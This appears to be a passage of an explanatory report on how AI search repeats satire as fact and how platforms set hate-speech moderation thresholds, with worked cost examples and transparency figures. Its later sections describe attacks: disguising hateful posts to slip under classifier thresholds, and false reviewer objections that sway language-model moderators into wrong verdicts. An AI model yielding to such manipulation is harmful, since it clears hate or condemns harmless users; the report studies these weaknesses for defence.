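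Google responded by limiting satire and humour in AI Overviews and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. It added that AI Overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. This figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because an answer can be wrong without being harmful or obscene.

In another case, a neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic found that Google's AI search was presenting "Kyloren syndrome" as a real illness. The writer had invented it years earlier for a spoof scientific paper. The Decoder found that ChatGPT's search identified the paper as satire and that Perplexity, another AI search service, did not cite it.

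Google still had this problem in June 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) describes at least 20 cases in which AI Overviews made the same mistake with fiction rather than satire, presenting monsters from an online horror-writing project as real.

### Later tests of language models

Only an unreliable page was available for the rocks answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) created a similar situation in *The SMeL Test*. They invented 600 government agencies, crimes and disasters, then used a language model to write documents about them in the style of sources such as fan fiction, anonymous forum posts and unsigned conspiracy theories. For each question, they gave the tested model one unreliable document containing an answer and 15 irrelevant ones. All 16 had web addresses. They instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy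 sources and to admit when it did not know the answer.

Every model repeated the unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different answer. They could also identify the better sources when asked, so their main problem was failing to use this ability consistently. Satire may therefore be most likely to mislead an AI search product when nobody has written seriously about the subject.

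The test did not focus on satire, and its models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, October 2026) tested six language models, only two of them newer than those in the earlier test, on explaining 500 satirical articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian site. The models could search the web and had to identify the real event, person or trend behind each joke.

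Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 on this task. About half of their answers received the lowest score, often because they described invented people and events as real. The two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on 100 of the Australian articles and scored almost full marks for explaining how the satire worked.

The small models' scores may be slightly too low, because another language model graded the answers and was stricter than the three researchers who checked a sample of 50. The stronger models' results are weak evidence of whether they would recognise satire unprompted, because the instructions identified the articles as satire. The small models received the same instructions and still repeated invented events as fact, so a company that uses a small model to save money could make this mistake even when the model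 has been told that an article is satire.

### Who gains from passing as satire

Chen and colleagues, in their attacks on SATNews, tried to make satire pass as verified news. Few satirists would want this, because Facebook's rules on reach and on hate speech have made exceptions for satire. A satirist might want to avoid the satire label so as to appear in Google's AI Overviews, but this seems a minor benefit.

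A publisher of false stories has more to gain from the opposite mistake. Poynter describes a network of sites run by Christopher Blair, which used false headlines such as "Black Soldier Killed In Niger Was A Deserter" to attract shares and advertising money. Each site had a satire label in its footer, which Blair could point to if anyone challenged a story, but people who saw only the headline on Facebook would not see the label.

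This kind of publisher wants the platform to treat its stories as satire while readers take them for news. Experiments by Garrett and Poulsen suggest that a clear satire label beside the headline would make readers less likely to believe or share the story. A platform could therefore offer its satire exemption only to publishers that accept such a label on every post. The label might spoil some of the surprise in honest satirists' jokes, but it would do much more harm to a hoax publisher, which needs readers to believe its stories.

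To test the more important attack, researchers could start with false stories that a classifier identifies correctly, alter them, and count how many it then labels as satire. They would also need to show the altered stories to readers, because an alteration would be valid only if readers still took the story for real news. If readers recognise the story as a joke, it no longer deceives them, and the classifier is right to call it satire.

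Some false stories would probably pass unchanged. Even the most accurate model in *WISE* mislabelled about 12% of titles, counting fake news and satire together. Several models in the tests by Smădu and colleagues took strange wording for satire, so such wording might let more false stories through. But it would also make readers suspicious, so fewer of these changes would probably be valid.

Someone can also copy a satirical article and publish it as news, which takes even less effort. A platform could find exact copies by comparing new posts with the archives of known satirical sites. This would not catch a joke retold in one serious sentence, like the statements in the surveys. In that form the claim is no longer satire, and the platform would have to check whether it is true.

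### The harm from a wrong or missing label

A wrong label is usually easier to reverse than a removal. People could read the Bee's article throughout the dispute, and Facebook withdrew the rating within about a day. Twitter, by contrast, suspended Titanic's whole account.

A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original warning, and some readers may continue to distrust the publisher. If a platform also reduces a satirical site's reach, fewer people find its articles, and a site that depends on advertising could lose much of its income even though every article stays online. This loss can be hard to prove because the publisher doesn't know how many readers an article would otherwise have had.

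Unlabelled satire often harms the person it jokes about. Furtick had to deny a contract that did not exist. The Bee also invented a hostile remark about Jews and attributed it to congresswoman Ilhan Omar, and 20% of the Republicans in the study by Poulsen and colleagues thought it was definitely real. A label added later would not reach people who had heard the claim from someone else.

Satire repeated as fact in an AI search summary is harder for outsiders to correct than satire shared on Facebook. On Facebook, a fact checker could flag a misleading post and readers would see the warning. An AI search summary has no post to flag, and neither the satirist nor the person in the joke has control over it, so the company that runs the search product has to find and correct the mistake.

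## Setting a threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

Removing a joke by mistake and leaving a hateful post online do different kinds of harm, but a platform has to weigh them against each other whenever it chooses a threshold. If it can say how many times worse one error is than the other, a short calculation gives the best threshold.

### The threshold rule

Write *p* for the probability that a post is hateful, C_FP for the cost of flagging an acceptable post (a false positive), and C_FN for the cost of leaving a hateful post up (a false negative). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

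*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and in the reverse case it is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad.

At a threshold of 0.2, one in five of the posts that just meet it is hateful, so the platform accepts four false alarms to catch one more hateful post. The same rule works for a credibility task, where *p* is the probability that a story is false.

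### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 20% of the posts with a score of 0.2 are hateful, and likewise for every other score. A classifier that is calibrated on its test data can still be badly wrong on a platform, because hateful posts are much rarer there. Suppose half the posts in a test set are hateful and a post scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 5 posts in 1,000 are hateful, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for this post are then 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%. A platform can correct for this if it knows roughly how common hateful posts are.

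Perturbation is harder to correct for because it lowers the scores of hateful posts but not of acceptable ones. Suppose 10,000 posts score 0.1 and 1,000 of them are hateful, so the score matches the actual rate. Attackers then disguise 2,000 other hateful posts so that they also score 0.1. Now 3,000 of the 12,000 posts with that score, or 25%, are hateful. With a threshold of 0.2, the platform should flag all of them, but it flags none because their score is still 0.1.

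Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides the raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes all the scores more or less extreme but keeps the posts in the same order, so it can't separate a disguised post at 0.1 from a harmless one at 0.1. The platform could instead recalibrate on a fresh sample that includes disguised posts, which works until the attackers' methods or numbers change. Many attack programs also stop as soon as the label flips, so altered posts tend to collect just below the threshold, wherever the platform sets it.

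### A worked example with a million posts

Of 1,000,000 posts, 5,000 are hateful. A classifier catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the other 995,000, so it misses 500 hateful posts and raises 9,950 false alarms. Only 31% of the posts it flags are hateful. If a calibrated classifier used a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the posts it flagged would be hateful, so either this classifier's threshold is lower or its scores are not calibrated.

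Suppose users disguise a fifth of the hateful posts, or 1,000 posts. The classifier would have caught 900 of these without the disguise. If it now misses 72.4% of those 900, as it did with abusive tweets under the rule-based attack, total misses rise by about 652, to 1,152. False alarms stay at 9,950 because the acceptable posts are unaltered.

The platform could respond by lowering the threshold. In the table, at the slightly lower threshold, the classifier flags 1.1% of acceptable posts and catches 400 more hateful ones. At the much lower threshold, it flags 2% and catches 700 more. The 400 and 700 are invented for illustration, and a platform would have to measure its own figures. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of the less serious error.

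| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is four times worse | Cost if a false alarm is four times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 500 | 9,950 | 11,950 | 40,300 |
| A fifth of hateful posts perturbed | 1,152 | 9,950 | 14,558 | 40,952 |
| Same, slightly lower threshold | 752 | 10,945 | 13,953 | 44,532 |
| Same, much lower threshold | 452 | 19,900 | 21,708 | 80,052 |
| No classifier | 5,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

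If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the slightly lower threshold is worth it, because it adds about 2.5 false alarms for each extra hateful post it catches. The much lower threshold isn't worth it, even if a better classifier caught every hateful post. Raising the share of acceptable posts flagged from 1% to 2% adds 9,950 false alarms, which are as bad as 2,488 misses, and there are only 1,152 misses to recover. Acceptable posts outnumber hateful ones so heavily that a small increase in the share flagged outweighs any gain in hateful posts caught.

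If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, using this classifier does about eight times as much harm as using none, even before anyone alters text to fool it. It would need a much higher threshold.

### How users value right and wrong decisions

The fourfold ratios are made up. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure the real ones by asking social media users. They recruited 24 people for a pilot and 136 for the main survey, and showed them 40 tweets, half of them hateful, with decisions by an invented platform, SocialNet. When SocialNet judged a post hateful, it ranked the post lower in the feed. When it was unsure, it withheld its decision and left the post visible until a moderator checked it within 24 hours.

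Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half could answer with any positive number, so a decision twice as bad could get a number twice as large. The researchers divided each person's numbers by that person's largest and multiplied by 100. The other half used a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers treated ratings of disagreement as negative numbers.

| SocialNet's decision | Open-ended scale | 1–100 scale |
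|---|---|---|
| Hateful post ranked lower | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Acceptable post left alone | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Acceptable post ranked lower | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Hateful post left alone | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Decision withheld | −4.82 | −16.37 |

In the study by Lammerts and colleagues, users rated a miss as worse than a false alarm on both scales, although the researchers write that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished. On the open-ended scale, a miss was about 1.7 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 16.69/(16.69 + 28.08) = 0.37. The other scale gives a threshold of 0.45.

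Those thresholds ignore the value of correct decisions. Including it means replacing each cost with the full difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. That difference is 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01 for an acceptable post and 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23 for a hateful one, so the threshold becomes 53.01/99.24 = 0.53. Whether users favour catching hate or protecting acceptable posts therefore depends on whether the calculation includes the value of correct decisions.

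A threshold for removal should probably be higher than these figures suggest. The pilot described flagged posts as "removed", but the researchers changed this to "ranked lower" because removal could be controversial. The main survey had only 68 people per scale. Respondents agreed closely about how bad misses were, less about false alarms, and hardly at all about withheld decisions.

If the classifier can withhold a decision and ask a moderator, it needs two thresholds. Counting only the costs of errors and of delay, flagging a post is better than asking when (1 − *p*) × 16.69 is less than 4.82, which means *p* is above 0.71. Leaving the post alone is better than asking when *p* × 28.08 is less than 4.82, which means *p* is below 0.17. Posts between those thresholds should go to the moderator.

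When Lammerts and colleagues applied their values to three hate-speech classifiers, they used a single confidence threshold for both labels. Counting only errors and delay, the best threshold on familiar data was between 0.79 and 0.83. At those thresholds, the classifiers withheld 20% to 32% of their decisions, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to between 92% and 93%. On tweets from a different dataset, the best threshold withheld at least 98% of decisions, because the classifiers were often wrong while very confident. Temperature scaling, used on two of the three classifiers, didn't prevent this. Nobody had altered those tweets to deceive a classifier, so calibration can fail badly even without an attack.

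### Meta's shift towards fewer removals

In January 2025 Meta in effect decided that it had been giving too little weight to false alarms. It kept searching for illegal posts and severe violations, but for less severe ones it began to rely more on users to report a problem first, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the time of that report, and had cut them by more than 75% by the time of the next, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

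A platform can make fewer mistakes without making better decisions. If it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, it can halve its mistakes by removing only 500 posts at the same error rate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals fell by up to 50%, with 3.4 million hateful-conduct posts removed from January to March. Much of the first drop in mistakes may therefore have come from removing fewer posts.

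The downside should be more missed violations. Meta said that violating content stayed about as rare as before in most areas, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, objected that Meta had also changed how it assessed and reported violations such as hate speech, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. That objection seems right for hate speech in particular, because Meta loosened its hate-speech rule in the same month.

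Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a fairer measure than the number of mistakes because a platform can't improve it by randomly skipping removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which could still mean nearly 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion items posted.

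A software bug very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives late in 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, so precision for hate speech alone could be much lower. Readers also can't infer Meta's threshold from them, because the removals Meta was least sure about are more likely to be mistakes than the average removal.

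### Error rates reported in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the eight largest social media platforms' figures for July to December 2025, which cover all kinds of violation.

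| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure when violations are rare. YouTube's systems missed almost every violation and were still right 98.9% of the time. In the worked example, a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.5% of the time.

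The platforms also can't have measured the same thing. If *P* is precision, *R* is recall and π is the share of the checked posts that break the rules, then

accuracy = 1 − π × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts false alarms. Solving for π suggests that about 1% of the posts behind YouTube's figures broke the rules, compared with about 96% of those behind TikTok's. TikTok's high recall may therefore be weak evidence of its recall on ordinary posts. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, and it reported 84%.

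Errors may also differ greatly between languages, but only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for seven.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that the EU rules don't define accuracy. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and then raise that share by granting fewer appeals. The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance.

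Agarwal and two colleagues at Meta propose a check that needs no sample of posts. Every removal that a platform reverses on the original evidence is a mistake it has admitted, so successful appeals give a minimum number of false positives. Suppose a platform promises 97% precision, removes a million posts and restores 47,000 after appeals. It has reversed 4.7% of its removals, but its promise allows only 3% to be wrong. It has therefore broken the promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error. Similarly, posts removed only after a user reports them give a minimum number of misses. Both counts are minimums because many people never appeal or report. The researchers have not tried the method on real data.

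### False objections in both directions

Human review can introduce mistakes as well as correct a classifier's. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that classify a post, receive feedback from a human reviewer and then classify it again. The researchers wrote false objections to correct verdicts, some meant to clear hateful posts and others to condemn harmless ones. The objections ranged from simple disagreement to a false reason combined with a shifted definition of hate speech.

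The table shows the percentage of posts judged correctly before and after that combined objection. SBIC is a dataset of posts about social stereotypes, and IHC focuses on implicit hate.

| Model | SBIC, hateful | SBIC, harmless | IHC, hateful | IHC, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7 → 56.1 | 90.1 → 70.6 | 75.7 → 60.5 | 76.8 → 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3 → 64.2 | 80.2 → 38.9 | 86.0 → 60.7 | 66.9 → 24.0 |
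| Qwen3-8B | 85.2 → 38.1 | 66.6 → 6.4 | 93.6 → 57.0 | 35.8 → 2.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0 → 59.8 | 91.5 → 30.3 | 72.8 → 69.9 | 70.6 → 15.1 |

It was easier to get most of these models to label a harmless post hateful than to label a hateful one harmless. GPT-5.1 was a slight exception on SBIC, and Llama 3.1 8B generally showed the opposite pattern. None of the four is among the strongest models of October 2026, so newer ones may be harder to sway.

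Perturbing hateful posts didn't change the number of false alarms in the worked example, but false objections to harmless posts could increase it. If people objected to 10,000 harmless posts that GPT-5.1 had passed, its results on SBIC suggest that it would then label about 2,200 of them hateful. Moving the threshold can't solve this, because a higher threshold would protect harmless posts but also make it easier to get hateful ones cleared.

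The objections also distorted the scores, even when they did not change the verdict. In tests of the two small open models on SBIC, the probability of the correct label moved by more than 0.15 for 6.5% of the hateful posts with unchanged verdicts and 11.2% of the harmless ones.

A neutral request to reconsider did not restore the original verdicts. A second reviewer's comment supporting the correct verdict raised the two small models' accuracy on hateful posts to almost 99% or more, but it barely improved their accuracy on harmless posts and sometimes lowered it. Asking the model to disregard the feedback mainly improved accuracy on harmless posts. On SBIC, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them from 6.4% to 47.0%, still well below the original 66.6%.

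The attack requires someone who can pose as a reviewer, or a real reviewer acting in bad faith. A platform that passed users' appeals to a language model might face the same problem. The platform could have a second model judge the post without seeing the appeal.

### Choosing an action by how far it can be undone

The cost of a false positive depends on what the platform does to the post.

| Action | What the platform can undo | What it can't undo |
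|---|---|---|
| Removal | It can restore the post and lift any penalty | The readers and replies lost in the meantime |
| Reduced reach | It can rank the post normally again | The lost views, which the author may never notice |
| Label | It can withdraw the label | The impression left on people who saw it |
| Human review before any action | Nothing has happened to the post yet | The harm a hateful post does while it waits |

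A milder action does less harm to acceptable posts, but it also prevents less harm from hateful ones. If an action prevents harm *B* when a post is hateful and does harm *C* when it is acceptable, it is better than doing nothing when *p*, the probability that the post is hateful, is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose removal prevents *B* = 10 units of harm on a hateful post and does *C* = 10 to an acceptable one, while reduced reach has *B* = 6 and *C* = 2. Reduced reach is better than doing nothing when the probability that a post is hateful is above 2/8 = 0.25. Removal prevents 4 more units of harm than reduced reach on a hateful post and does 8 more to an acceptable one, so it is better than reduced reach only above 8/12 = 0.67. The platform should therefore leave posts below 0.25 alone, reduce the reach of those between 0.25 and 0.67, and remove the rest. If removal were the only option,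 its threshold would be 10/20 = 0.5, and the platform would remove a post at 0.55 as well as one at 0.95.

Removal is easier to challenge than reduced reach because the author usually knows about it. Meta lets people appeal, except where there are extreme safety concerns, and also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself, according to the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. People in the EU can then go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts removed in the last six months and about harmful posts left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026).

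Human review is the easiest action to reverse, but a platform has limited capacity for it. In the worked example without perturbation, the classifier flags 14,450 of every million posts. Checking them at one minute each would take about 240 hours, and moderators would have to read thousands of hateful posts, a burden that Lammerts and colleagues did not include in their values.
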